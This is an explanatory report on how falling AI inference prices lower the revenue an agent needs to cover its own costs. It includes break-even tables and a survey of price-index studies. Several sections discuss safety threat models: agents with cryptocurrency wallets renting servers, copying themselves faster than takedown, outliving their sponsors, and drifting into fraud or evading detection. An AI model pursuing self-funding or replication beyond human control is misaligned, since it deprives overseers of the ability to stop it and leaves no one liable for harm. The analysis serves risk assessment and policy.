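# Falling inference costs and the revenue an AI agent needs to sustain itself

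## What it means for an AI agent to cover its own costs

An AI agent is a computer program that uses an AI model to pursue a goal through a long series of steps, with little or no human supervision. People use agents to repair software, answer customers, trade and take on freelance work. Each step costs money because it requires running the model again. An agent covers its own costs when its work earns at least as much over some period as the agent costs to run over that period.

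The income an AI agent needs to cover its own costs has been falling. The price of running a model of a given ability has dropped steeply, and small models that anyone can download now do work that once needed the largest ones. This matters to researchers who study how AI systems could cause serious harm, and to anyone drafting a law that would treat an AI system differently once it can support itself.

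### Why every step costs money

The word "agent" has a fairly settled meaning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines it as an AI that makes plans to achieve goals, adapts during multi-step tasks with uncertain outcomes, and acts on its surroundings, for example by creating files or handing tasks to other agents. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it in nearly the same words and distinguishes the model from its "scaffolding", the tools and connecting code (a memory, a web browser, a computer interface) that turn the model's output into actions.

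Inference means running a trained model to produce output, and it costs money every time the model runs. Before release, the developer also pays for training, the computation that creates the model. Training a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues. Suppliers bill inference by the token, a unit of text roughly the size of a word fragment, and usually charge more for output tokens (the text the model produces) than for input tokens (the text it receives).

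A chatbot typically runs its model once to answer a question, while an agent works in rounds. In each round, the model reads a prompt and writes some text and a command for a tool. The surrounding software carries out the command and adds the result to the prompt for the next round. The model retains nothing between calls, so it has to process the whole history again each time. If an agent starts with 5,000 tokens of instructions and each round adds 1,000 more, the history is 105,000 tokens long after 100 rounds, but the model has processed 5.45 million input tokens in total. Doubling the number of rounds raises that total to nearly 21 million. At a hypothetical price of $1 per million input tokens, the 100-round job costs $5.45 and the 200-round job costs $20.90.

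Suppliers reduce this cost with caching. They keep the processed form of text the model has already handled and charge less when that text is sent again. The cost estimate in *Beyond Token Savings* (2026), a study of ways to shorten agents' histories, assumes that cached input costs a tenth as much as fresh input. At that rate, and if every repeated token is cached, the cost of the 100-round job falls from $5.45 to about 64 cents, most of which is still for repeated text.

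In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models attempt each of 500 software faults four times, using a standard test set called SWE-bench Verified. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn chat about code, and input tokens made up most of the cost even with caching. On the same task, the most expensive of the four runs cost on average about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used thirty times as many tokens as another.

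Failed tasks cost money too, and often more than successful ones. The models generally used more tokens on the 100 tasks that all eight failed than on the 230 that all of them solved, and Kimi-K2 used about 2 million more per task. Bai and colleagues suggest that the models can't reliably detect when a task is beyond them, so the agent keeps rereading files and retrying. The models' predictions of their own token use correlated only weakly to moderately with actual use (0.39 at best) and were systematically too low. An agent that based a fixed price on such a prediction would tend to charge less than the job cost.

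An agent's running cost is everything someone must pay to operate it: inference, outside tools, a server, transaction fees, and failed attempts.

### Rented models and downloaded ones

Who is paid for inference depends on how the developer releases the model. A company can keep the model's parameters, the numbers set in training that determine its output, on machines it controls. It then sells access by the token through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send prompts and receive output. The company can raise the price, monitor traffic for abuse, or close a customer's account.

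An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its parameters, or weights, for anyone to download. Bengio and colleagues give Meta's Llama 4 and the Chinese developer DeepSeek's R1 as examples. Anyone with suitable hardware can run such a model, so running it costs as much as the machine and its electricity, or whatever the cheapest competing host charges. The developer also cannot undo publication. Platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, but they cannot recall copies that people have stored or posted elsewhere, and the developer cannot make users adopt a corrected version.

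With open weights, a self-supporting agent depends on one fewer party that could refuse it service, but somebody must still supply the computer. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that some cloud and inference services accept cryptocurrency, which makes this obstacle easier to overcome. A program that holds the key to a cryptocurrency wallet can pay such a service without a bank account or a legal identity.

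### Why safety researchers care about income

Kinniment and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, gave the name "autonomous replication and adaptation" (ARA) to an agent's ability to acquire resources, copy itself, and adapt to new obstacles in the outside world. Acquiring resources includes making money and buying computing power. They argue that the risk from a system becomes harder to bound once it can do all this. This is plausible because testing a model with a fixed budget and fixed tools doesn't show much about what it could do if it could get more of both.

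That definition includes income because agents usually stop running for financial reasons. Somebody pays for the model and the server, and the agent stops when that person loses interest or runs out of money. Qu and colleagues describe today's typical agent as bound to a sponsor in this way. An agent that earns enough to buy its own inference and hosting no longer needs the sponsor's money and may keep running after its operator has disappeared. Courts would then have trouble finding someone to hold liable for harm it did, because the law currently assigns liability to developers, deployers and operators.

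In Qu and colleagues' staged scheme, an agent that only covers its own costs still runs on a particular host, which can shut it down no matter how much money the agent has. The agent becomes hard to remove only when it can also set up new copies faster than others take them down. In April 2026, Qu and colleagues reported no fully self-sustaining agent but thought one was possible in the near term.

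Ongoing costs may also affect what an agent does. An agent that adjusts its behaviour to keep revenue up may end up doing illegal work, such as phishing, that pays better than legal work, even if its developer did not intend this. Qu and colleagues think that training a model to respect legal and ethical limits would make this much less likely but would not rule it out. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that when an agent's copies vary, those that make money more efficiently or evade detection better will displace the rest, without anyone choosing that outcome. The argument holds only if copies differ from one another and inherit what made their parents profitable, and neither is guaranteed.

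Bengio and colleagues treat autonomous replication as one of several abilities that could contribute to loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Some of the experts they survey consider such scenarios implausible, while others think outcomes as bad as human extinction are possible. On their account, a system would also need a tendency to use its abilities against human control, and people would have to deploy it somewhere that gave it the opportunity. An agent with a wallet already has a small part of that opportunity, because it is allowed to make payments.

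An agent's ability to copy itself is separate from its ability to earn money, and some tests measure only copying. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete working copy of itself on other machines without human supervision. The definition does not specify who pays for those machines, so an agent could meet it on its operator's cluster, at its operator's expense, without earning any money.

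### Earning, breaking even and paying for a copy

"An agent that makes money" can mean four different things, the weakest of which is that the agent earns some revenue. Qu and colleagues cite a developer's account of an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and brought in about $200 in a week. We can't tell whether it made a profit or a loss without knowing what the posts cost to produce.

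An agent breaks even when its revenue equals its running cost. The income this requires, per day or per job, is the agent's break-even bar. An agent is self-funding when its revenue covers its running cost over a stated period with no human subsidy. The period matters because an agent can cover its costs for a week and still lose money over the year. Qu and colleagues frame the test in terms of expected revenue and add that an agent need not be profitable at everything, or all the time; a narrow line of work that pays intermittently would be enough.

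An agent's surplus is the revenue left after it pays its costs. The agent can keep this money as a reserve against bad weeks, but the developer may share its wallet or take a cut above some balance. To fund a copy of itself, the agent must save enough to pay for a second server and keep the new instance running until it earns money. Even simple programs face this cost. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes a system in which each new instance pays in Bitcoin for a commercially rented server.

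Suppose an agent earns $10 a day but initially costs $30 a day to run, and a sponsor pays the difference. As inference gets cheaper, the agent's daily bill falls in stages to $3. Suppose also that a copy of the agent needs enough money for thirty days of running costs before it starts.

| Daily bill | Left over from $10 of income | Stake for one copy | Days to save the stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | −$20 | $900 | never |
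| $10 | $0 | $300 | never |
| $9 | $1 | $270 | 270 |
| $3 | $7 | $90 | 13 |

The agent becomes self-funding when its bill falls to $10, but it then has no money left for anything else. The drop from $9 to $3 changes its position far more, because cheaper inference both increases its surplus and reduces the stake it needs to start a copy. The wait for a copy falls from nine months to under two weeks. If lawmakers are chiefly worried about agents that multiply, break-even is an early and rather crude warning.

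The table holds income at $10, but in a real market income might fall as costs do. Agents that cost less to run can also charge less, and Qu and colleagues expect them to push down pay for standardised digital tasks. How far pay would fall is an empirical question, but if the going rate for this agent's work fell from $10 to $1 along with its bill, the agent would depend on its sponsor as much as before.

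If a law imposed special duties on any AI system whose revenue covers its running cost, it would not apply to this agent when the bill is $30 a day but would apply when the bill is $3, even though the agent's model, customers and revenue are the same. If the drafters wanted to catch agents that can keep running without a sponsor, the law is working, because at $3 a day this one can. But they may have chosen break-even as a sign of unusual capability, assuming that only a very able system could cover its costs. In that case the sign has lost much of its value, since a mediocre agent can now break even. As costs keep falling, it is an open question what such a rule will indicate and whether its drafters can keep it aimed at the systems they had in mind.

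## The arithmetic of breaking even

Whether an agent covers its costs depends on which costs are counted. Qu and colleagues list them as part of a four-level scheme that ranks agents by how little they depend on a human sponsor.

### Four levels and one inequality

At Level 1, the sponsor provides the accounts, computing power and means of payment, and can end the agent by stopping the program or cancelling its credentials. A Level 2 agent holds and spends its own money, for example through a cryptocurrency wallet, and its expected income covers its bills. A Level 3 agent can also rent new machines and move its keys, instructions and memory onto them without help, so losing one machine doesn't end it. A Level 4 agent can also rewrite its strategies and code when conditions change, test the new version, and go back to the old one if the new one does worse. Agents at Levels 3 and 4 still need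 enough income to cover their bills, including the cost of any new machines.

Level 2 begins when the following holds over a chosen period, such as a day or a week:

> expected revenue ≥ inference + tools + cloud + transactions + retries

Inference is what the agent pays for model calls, or for a rented graphics processor if it runs an open-weight model itself. Tools covers outside services, such as a paid database or another company's model. Cloud covers storage and the server that runs the agent's own program. Transactions covers the fees for moving cryptocurrency, and retries covers the inference and tool calls wasted on failed attempts.

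Transaction fees can set a minimum price for a job. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026), a design proposal with no measurements of its own, puts the usual card-processing fee at 30 cents plus a percentage. That fee would take more than half the price of a 50-cent job, which is one reason designers of self-paying agents prefer cryptocurrency networks that charge a fraction of a cent.

The list leaves out some costs of a real business, including marketplace commissions, refunds, tax, and pay for anyone hired to check the work. It also rightly leaves out the cost of training the model, because the developer has already paid it.

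Because the inequality concerns expected values, an agent can satisfy it and still run out of money. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes a system where this would stop the agent, because the software deducts a charge from the agent's account every cycle and does not run the next cycle if the balance is below a floor. The agent in that design so far only spends money.

Suppose an agent spends $10 a day on one attempt at a job that pays $400, and succeeds one time in forty. Its expected revenue is $10 a day, so it meets the Level 2 condition exactly. If it starts with $300, it has a 47% chance of going broke before its first payday. If the daily cost halves to $5, the same $300 lasts sixty days and the chance drops to 22%. Cheaper inference therefore lowers the revenue an agent needs to break even and makes its savings last longer.

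### What a failed attempt adds to the bill

Customers usually pay only for finished work, so revenue from the jobs that succeed has to cover the cost of those that fail. In *Cost-of-Pass*, Erol, El and colleagues (2025) define the cost of one correct answer as the expected cost of an attempt divided by the probability that it succeeds. At a 50% success rate, the price of a finished job must cover two attempts, and at 10% it must cover ten. Qu and colleagues cite a 2.5% success rate for a leading agent on the Remote Labor Index, a set of freelance-style projects. At that rate the price must cover 40 attempts, or $120 if each attempt costs $3. The 2.5% figure dates from October 2025 and agents have improved since, so this example illustrates the formula but is a poor estimate of today's costs.

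Thirty-nine of those forty attempts belong in the retry term of the Level 2 condition. Dividing by the success rate already accounts for the failed attempts, so adding a separate allowance for retries counts them twice.

Erol and colleagues' formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. That is often wrong when an agent retries a single job, because an agent that lacks the skill will probably fail on the fortieth try as well. The formula is more accurate for an agent that tries many different jobs once each. If it spends $3 on each of 1,000 jobs and completes 25, it has spent $3,000, or $120 per payment, whether or not the outcomes were independent.

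The break-even payment also depends on how much a failure costs compared with a success. Bai and colleagues found that agents generally use more tokens on the tasks they fail. If a failed attempt costs twice as much as a successful one, then at a 2.5% success rate the payment for each success must cover the cost of 79 successful attempts. If the agent could recognise a hopeless job and give up after spending a tenth of the cost of a successful attempt, the figure would be 4.9. It is 40 when failures and successes cost the same, so giving up early would save about as much as an eightfold fall in token prices.

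### Costs that fall and costs that don't

To break even, an agent needs enough revenue to cover its total costs. When those costs fall, the percentage drop in the revenue it needs is the average of the percentage drops in each cost, weighted by that cost's share of the total. Suppose an agent spends $24 a day on inference and $6 on everything else. These figures are illustrative, but $24 is roughly what it would cost to run an agent around the clock at $1 an hour, a figure that Qu and colleagues quote from the developer MiniMax for its M2.5 model in certain configurations. Inference is 80% of this agent's costs, so if inference gets 40% cheaper and nothing else changes, the agent needs 32% less revenue (80% of 40%).

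Estimates of how fast inference gets cheaper differ widely, so the table uses four rates. It assumes the agent does the same work with the same number of tokens.

| Fall in inference cost per year | Inference per day after one year | Bar after one year | Fall in the bar | Bar after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $14.40 | $20.40 | 32% | $14.64 |
| 3 times cheaper | $8.00 | $14.00 | 53% | $8.67 |
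| 10 times cheaper | $2.40 | $8.40 | 72% | $6.24 |
| 13 times cheaper | $1.85 | $7.85 | 74% | $6.14 |

After one year at the tenfold rate, inference is only 29% of the agent's total costs, so a second tenfold cut lowers break-even revenue by just 26%. However cheap inference gets, the agent must still earn $6 a day to cover its other costs. By that point, those costs deserve more attention than the model. Cutting inference costs thirteenfold instead of tenfold in the first year saves another 55 cents a day, while cutting the other costs by a tenth saves 60 cents.

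Whether the floor matters depends on how much the agent takes in. At $10 a day, it breaks even within the first year at the tenfold rate, in the second year at the threefold rate, and in the fourth year if inference prices fall 40% a year. At $5 a day, it never breaks even unless servers, tools and payments also get cheaper.

### Why a falling token price may not lower the cost of a job

The table holds the agent's token use and success rate fixed. In practice both change, often because the operator switches to a newer model. The inference cost of a completed job is the price per token, times the tokens used per attempt, divided by the success rate. If the price falls tenfold and the agent uses ten times as many tokens, the cost of the job stays the same.

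This can happen easily, because an agent rereads its whole history in every round. In the first section's example, going from 100 rounds to 200 nearly quadrupled the input tokens, so an operator who lets an agent work twice as long can lose almost all the savings from a fourfold price cut. Qu and colleagues observe that inference is getting cheaper quickly, while advanced agent software such as OpenClaw can consume a great many tokens. They also complain that few benchmarks measure revenue and running cost together, which makes it hard to tell whether falling prices outweigh rising token use for any particular kind of work.

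Using more tokens can still be worth it if the agent succeeds more often. If an agent uses four times as many tokens and its success rate rises from 10% to 60%, each completed job costs a third less. Erol and colleagues measured this trade-off on models released up to early 2025. On two-digit addition, OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, cost about 400 times as much per correct answer as Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, o1 was cheaper. Correct answers cost $2.85 on average with o1 available and $15.33 with the small model. (Both figures assume that a human expert takes over any problem the expert can solve more cheaply.) They also tested techniques for improving a given model's results, such as asking it the same question several times and taking the most common answer. These rarely improved accuracy enough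 to justify the extra tokens.

Raising an agent's success rate spreads every cost over more paid jobs, while a lower token price reduces only the inference cost. Doubling the success rate halves both the server cost and the inference cost per completed job. This gain is limited because the success rate can't exceed 100%.

### When rivals get the same discount

This arithmetic assumes that the agent's income stays the same as inference gets cheaper. Its income could fall, though, because competing agents and customers also pay less for inference. Lower costs therefore may not allow more agents to break even.

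After a tenfold fall in inference costs, the agent that earns $10 a day needs $8.40 a day to break even, so it makes a profit of $1.60 a day. If its revenue then drops by more than 16%, it loses money again, even though its break-even revenue has fallen by 72%.

Competition is likely to reduce what agents are paid. A drawing in the March 2026 draft by Qu and colleagues shows an agent earning $5 for work such as designing a poster and paying 75 cents in running costs. If this were a real business, anyone who could rent the same model could offer the poster for $4, and another seller could charge $2. Customers comfortable with the software could run an agent themselves for 75 cents and some effort. The price would keep falling until it just covered the costs of the cheapest seller whose posters were good enough.

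Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, likewise predict that pay for any work whose quality people can measure will fall towards the cost of the computing power it takes, however much training people once needed to do it. Their model is theoretical and contains no data on what buyers have paid. Qu and colleagues expect the pressure to be greatest on remote software work, especially at entry and middle level, because it comes in separable pieces that buyers can judge by objective tests.

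An agent that charges just enough to cover its costs still meets the Level 2 condition, but with no margin, a long enough run of bad weeks will empty any fixed reserve.

Cheaper inference can make it harder for a small independent agent to compete, because a large operator can spread the remaining costs over more jobs. Suppose the $30-a-day agent works alone and completes ten jobs a day, with each job costing $2.40 in inference and 60 cents in other costs. A company running thousands of agents on shared servers might pay the same for inference but only 10 cents a job for the rest, so the lone agent's cost of $3.00 a job is 20% higher than the company's $2.50. If inference then gets ten times cheaper and other costs stay the same, the lone agent's cost falls to 84 cents a job and the company's to 34 cents, making the lone agent about two and a half times as expensive.

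Cheaper work may also lead customers to buy more of it. If posters cost 80 cents, people might order ten times as many, and the market could then support more agents, each barely covering its costs.

Pay may not follow cost, though, if an agent has something rivals lack. That might be private data, a track record or established customers, but it is unlikely to be the model, since competitors can rent or download the same one. Catalini and colleagues think profits will move to whoever can supply trusted records of what is true, prove where work came from, or accept liability for errors in it. Companies are much better placed to do these things than an agent with no legal identity, which cannot sign an enforceable guarantee.

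Slow buyers are another exception. A customer on a yearly contract, or one who hasn't noticed how cheap the work has become, will keep paying the old rate for a while. The agent's margin shrinks as these customers catch up, which could take weeks or years. This exception seems plausible, but it is the least well-supported of them.

Illicit income is different because a fraud victim's loss doesn't depend on what the fraud cost to carry out, so cheaper inference adds directly to the margin. The law also keeps most would-be competitors out. This adds to the pull towards illegal work that Qu and colleagues warn about. If competition erodes the margin on legal work but not on illegal work, a growing share of the agents with money to spare could be those working illegally. Cheaper fraud detection and the seizure of agents' funds would work against this.

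### Who pays for checking the work

Another objection is that cheaper inference hardly changes the total cost, because a person has to check what the agent produces and that person's time costs far more than the tokens.

In Catalini and colleagues' model, the cost of having an agent do a task falls as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow. The cost of checking the result is an expert's wage multiplied by the time it takes to learn whether the result is good, divided by the expert's experience. A compiler reports a coding error in milliseconds, while an investor may wait years to learn that a decision was bad. More experienced experts check faster but charge more, so checking gets more expensive if their pay rises faster than their speed.

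Suppose a customer values a finished job at $100 and spends $20 of staff time checking each delivery. If half the deliveries are bad, the customer spends $40 on checking for every good one and will pay at most $60 for the job. The agent makes two attempts per payment, so it breaks even only if an attempt costs $30 or less. If the agent hired the checker itself, it could charge $100 but would pay the $40, so its limit would still be $30 per attempt. The agent bears the cost of checking either way, as an expense or as a lower price, so the missing entry in the Level 2 list matters less than it seems, provided that somebody does check.

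The objection holds up well in this example. If an attempt costs $5 in inference, each good job costs $50, of which $40 is checking. Cutting inference costs tenfold lowers the total only to $41. If the success rate is below 20%, checking costs more than the job is worth, so the business would lose money even if inference were free.

But the result depends on the $20. If automated software tests can check each delivery for 10 cents, a good job costs $10.20, and the tenfold cut in inference prices lowers that to $1.20. Catalini and colleagues point out that the first AI products to catch on were chat, images and short pieces of code, which a person can check in seconds. Inference is the main cost of such work, so its price matters a great deal.

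Customers could also have another AI model do the checking, and the cost of checking would then fall with the price of inference. But Catalini and colleagues warn that a checker built like the agent will tend to have the same weaknesses and approve some of its mistakes. Customers could instead stop checking, which Catalini and colleagues expect many firms to do because the firms keep the savings while other people bear much of the eventual damage. An agent that sells unchecked work can easily break even, at least until the faults are discovered.

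An agent can earn some income without anyone inspecting its work, such as trading profits or advertising revenue from a blog. Human checking is therefore a strong barrier only for long, hard-to-judge work sold to careful customers. Catalini and colleagues expect competition to push the price of easily checked work down to its cost, while work that keeps its price tends to be hard to check, so an honest agent has trouble finding jobs that are easy to verify and still pay well.

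### Narrow and occasional profit

Qu and colleagues accept that running costs may exceed revenue for now, but they argue that narrow or occasional profit would be enough.

An agent whose success rate varies between jobs can need fewer attempts per payment if it takes only the jobs it is more likely to complete. Suppose an agent fails all of 950 jobs and succeeds at half of another 50. Its overall success rate is 2.5%, so it needs an average of 40 attempts per payment if it takes every job, but only two if it takes just the 50. The difficulty is knowing in advance which 50 to take. Bai and colleagues doubt that current models can tell, but an operator with a record of past results could choose for the agent.

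Whether an agent with occasional work makes a profit depends mostly on the costs that continue while it is idle. Suppose inference costs $2.40 on a working day and the server and other costs come to $6 a day. An agent that finds $40 of work on one day in ten loses money if it pays the $6 every day, because its ten-day bill is $62.40. If it can shut the server down on idle days and pay 20 cents a day to store its files, the bill drops to $10.20 and the agent makes almost $30. Shutting down saves $52.20, far more than the $2.40 the agent would save if inference were free.

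This argument that a self-supporting agent is possible rests on little direct evidence. The March draft claimed that benchmarks already showed agents covering their costs on a range of tasks. The April version dropped that claim and stressed how little evidence there is that agents can support themselves over long periods. It also argued that a few such agents could matter a great deal if they were hard to shut down and could copy themselves, which makes the average agent's finances less relevant.

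Qu and colleagues expect the range of profitable work to widen as models and servers get cheaper. That is true for the first agent to find a niche, but the niche pays well only until rivals find it too. The agent then has to move to another, and Qu and colleagues count adapting this way without human guidance among the unsolved problems.

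## Price records: how fast a fixed level of ability gets cheaper

The break-even table in the previous section used annual falls in inference cost ranging from 40% to thirteenfold. Researchers published both rates in the autumn of 2026, and other estimates for the same market range from 7% to 900-fold a year. Most of the studies use the same public price lists and benchmark scores (a benchmark is a standard test given to many models). They disagree mainly because they hold different things fixed when measuring how prices change.

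### Three ways to measure one price fall

Suppose only one model is on sale in January. It scores 60 on some test and costs $10 per million tokens. By June its price hasn't changed, but two new models are also on sale. One also scores 60 and costs $2, and the other scores 80 and costs $10.

A matched-model index follows each model's own price from month to month and averages the changes. Here the index does not fall, because the only model on sale in both months still costs $10. The method works well for products that change slowly.

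To build a hedonic index, a researcher fits an equation that predicts a model's price from its quality and the month, then measures how much the predicted price for a given quality has changed. In June the two models that score 60 have a geometric mean price of $4.47, so this index falls by 55%.

The third approach is to pick a score and record the lowest price at which anyone can buy it, called the capability-matched price. For a score of 60, this price falls 80%, from $10 to $2.

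All three answers are correct, depending on whose prices are being measured. A customer who keeps the old model has saved nothing, while one who switches to the cheapest model that is good enough has saved 80%. The hedonic figure covers the whole market, including sellers a careful buyer would avoid.

### Early estimates of the price per token

In March 2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI trends, published its estimates of how fast the price of a given level of ability falls, which are still the most quoted. For six benchmarks, its researchers took the scores of well-known models such as GPT-4, found the cheapest later models that matched each score, and fitted a trend line to the prices. One of the longer price series is for matching GPT-3.5's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects.

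| Date | Cheapest model with at least GPT-3.5's score | Price per million tokens | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | GPT-3.5 | $20.00 | 64.8 |
| March 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | $2.00 | 68 |
| November 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo (November version) | $0.75 | 68 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 | 71 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 | 79 |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | $0.10 | 71 |
| October 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | $0.07 | 75 |

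The price of a fixed level of ability fell about 286-fold in 22 months. It fell tenfold in the first three months, when OpenAI released a cheaper successor to its own model. After that it fell about eightfold a year, still fast but much slower than the overall figure suggests.

Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a fixed score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the score. The 900-fold figure seems to come from the score that GPT-4o reached on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. The lowest price for that score fell from $7.50 in May 2024 to $0.12 in December, when Microsoft released its small model Phi 4. Epoch AI fitted a line to four prices from those seven months, which gives a rate of roughly 870-fold a year. That rate describes May to December 2024 and is very weak evidence about 2025. Epoch AI warned that the fastest falls were the most recent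 and might not last.

These figures also leave out how many tokens a model uses. That mattered less in 2023, when most models answered straight away. From late 2024 developers released reasoning models such as o1, which use so many tokens that they can cost more per question even when their price per token is lower.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) priced the whole test. They multiplied archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 by the number of tokens each model used on three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, and the software bugs in SWE-bench Verified. They kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score, because a cost-conscious buyer would ignore the rest. Among these models, the cost of reaching a given score fell fivefold to tenfold a year. When they included every model,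 the yearly reduction was smaller by almost a factor of two.

Prices fell 31-fold a year among models in the highest GPQA band but only 1.7-fold a year in the lowest. Gundlach and colleagues also tried to separate the causes of the decline. Anyone can host an open-weight model, so its price should be close to the cost of the computing. They therefore took the price trend for open-weight models alone and divided out the improvement in hardware prices. This left a decline of about threefold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms in a broad sense, including improved training data and designs that activate only part of the model for each token.

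### The market as a whole

Market-wide average prices mix models of very different ability. According to *À performance égale, le coût de l'IA chute plus vite* (2026), a daily index of token prices from the data company Silicon Data stood at 97 cents per million tokens on 1 September 2026. If buyers move to better models as prices fall, an average like this can stay flat while every level of ability gets cheaper.

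Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, sorted models into three price groups before fitting trends. Among economy models, which cost less than 50 cents per million input tokens, prices halved every 1.10 years, or fell roughly 1.9-fold a year. Among mid-priced models, between 50 cents and $5, they halved every 1.55 years, or fell roughly 1.6-fold a year. For flagship models, above $5, a steady exponential fall explained only 3% of the variation in prices, so there was no usable trend.

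Du grouped the models by price, which limits what the trends can show. A model costing less than $5 is not a flagship under this definition, however capable it is, so the flagship trend cannot show flagship-level ability becoming available below that price. Du's example of a mid-tier price path also starts with GPT-4 at $30, which the definition places among the flagships. The fitted trends for the two cheaper groups explain only 19% and 31% of the variation across 62 hand-collected prices. By contrast, Du also reports a fall from $60 for GPT-3 in June 2020 to 10 cents for the more capable Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025. That is a nearly fourfold fall per year.

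In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) set out to build an index like those statistical offices produce. The November 2026 version combines 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models with 4,605 benchmark scores. No benchmark covers every model, so Zhu used a method from educational testing that treats each benchmark as an exam with its own difficulty and ability to separate strong models from weak ones. The method gives every model a single ability score, even though no two models took the same set of exams.

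From January 2025 to July 2026, Zhu's matched-model index fell by 0.07 a year in logarithms, or about 7%. The hedonic index, calculated with a method Zhu had registered in advance, fell by 0.51 a year, or about 40%. The 95% interval for that decline is 10% to 59% a year, so its direction is more certain than its speed. Over the same months, the average posted price of models on sale rose by about 7% a year. Companies were replacing their models with better ones at similar prices and seldom cut the price of an existing model.

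Prices fell in steps, as we would expect from the toy example. Half of the total fall came in February and September 2025. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini entered the price data in February, and GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano in September. In the three months with the largest movements, models already on sale contributed little to the change in the index.

The price of a fixed level of ability rose by 0.05 in logs between January and July 2026, with an interval from a fall of 0.19 to a rise of 0.28. This is weak evidence that the long fall has ended, because a market that moves in steps can go seven months between them and the interval allows for a moderate decline. In August, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all cut or frozen their token prices within six weeks. Adding August to Zhu's series raises the annual fall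 from 0.51 to 0.73, but Zhu took that month's prices from live web pages and earlier ones from an archive, and attributes the increase to the change of source. Among the 203 models priced in both July and August, the median price did not change.

### A thirteenfold fall per question

The fastest decline among recent estimates comes from *The plunging price of thought*, a 2026 report by Roodman and Luke Emberson for Epoch AI. It estimates that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, which compounds to thirteenfold a year.

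The authors tracked the capability-matched price but, like Gundlach and colleagues, counted the tokens each model used. At each date they looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score. The Portuguese technology site Pplware lists the five benchmarks in *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*: the mock AIME, chess puzzles, the three easier tiers of the research-level mathematics test FrontierMath, GPQA Diamond, and a set of puzzles based on unfamiliar games.

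Roodman and Bye (2026) report in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 reached 75% on GPQA Diamond, after a correction for guessing, at about 30 cents a question. GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question, a 725-fold fall in less than 18 months. Roodman and Bye date o3 to 31 January 2025, when OpenAI released the smaller o3-mini. The full o3 came out in April, so if they mean the full model, the fall took about 15 months. Costs fell 16- to 19-fold a year on the mathematics tests and 7- to 10-fold on the games.

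The cost of reaching a given level of performance falls more slowly as that level ages. In the first quarter after a model reaches a new score, the cost of that score falls by about 66%, equivalent to 75-fold a year. Two years later it falls by 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest, as a possible explanation, that the first company to reach a level can charge extra for it until competitors arrive. Pplware notes that their report does not test this. One case in Du's data fits the explanation. In late 2024, OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for its reasoning model o1, and within months DeepSeek was selling its own reasoning model, R1, for 55 cents. Du infers that OpenAI's high price reflected market power, but DeepSeek could have been selling at a loss, so its low price alone doesn't prove this.

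Roodman and Bye describe a five-year trend, but direct measurements begin in 2023. For earlier years they rely on what they call coarser evidence, and Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* points out that the earlier part of the chart is an extrapolation.

### Why the estimates disagree

The table puts the studies in one unit, the number of times cheaper inference becomes in a year.

| Study | What it prices | Which models | Period | Times cheaper per year |
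|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI (2025) | Tokens | Cheapest that reaches a score | To early 2025 | 9 to 900 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Taking a whole benchmark | Those unbeaten on price and score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5 to 10 |
| Du | Input tokens | All within a price tier | 2020 to early 2026 | 1.9 (economy), 1.6 (mid-priced) |
| Zhu, matched models | Tokens | The same models over time | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.07 |
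| Zhu, hedonic | Tokens | All on sale, with ability held constant | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7 |
| Roodman | Answering a benchmark question | Cheapest that reaches a score | 2023 to 2026 | 13 |

Zhu averages over the whole market while Roodman follows the cheapest seller, but this difference seems to explain little of the gap between 1.7 and 13. In Zhu's data, the lowest price per token fell 1.6-fold a year among models above the median ability of January 2025, and 2.3-fold a year among models above the 75th percentile.

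Token use probably accounts for a larger part. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) reports that scoring about 27% on FrontierMath took roughly 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025, and only 5 million with GPT-5.2 in December. The total cost fell about threefold, even though GPT-5.2 cost roughly three times as much per token. A per-token index would have shown a price rise. Gundlach and colleagues had raised the opposite concern, that per-token figures exaggerate the fall because reasoning models write many more tokens. Both can be true, because the first reasoning models used far more tokens than their predecessors, and later ones have needed fewer to reach the same score.

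The measured rate of decline also depends on the level of ability and the period studied. Gundlach and colleagues find price falls of 31-fold at the top of the GPQA range and 1.7-fold at the bottom, and Roodman and Bye find that the decline slows as a level of ability ages. A study that follows recently reached scores will therefore report a faster decline than one that follows the middle of the market. Zhu's 19-month window includes seven months of 2026 without a fall, whereas Epoch AI's 2025 study ended during the fastest declines in its record.

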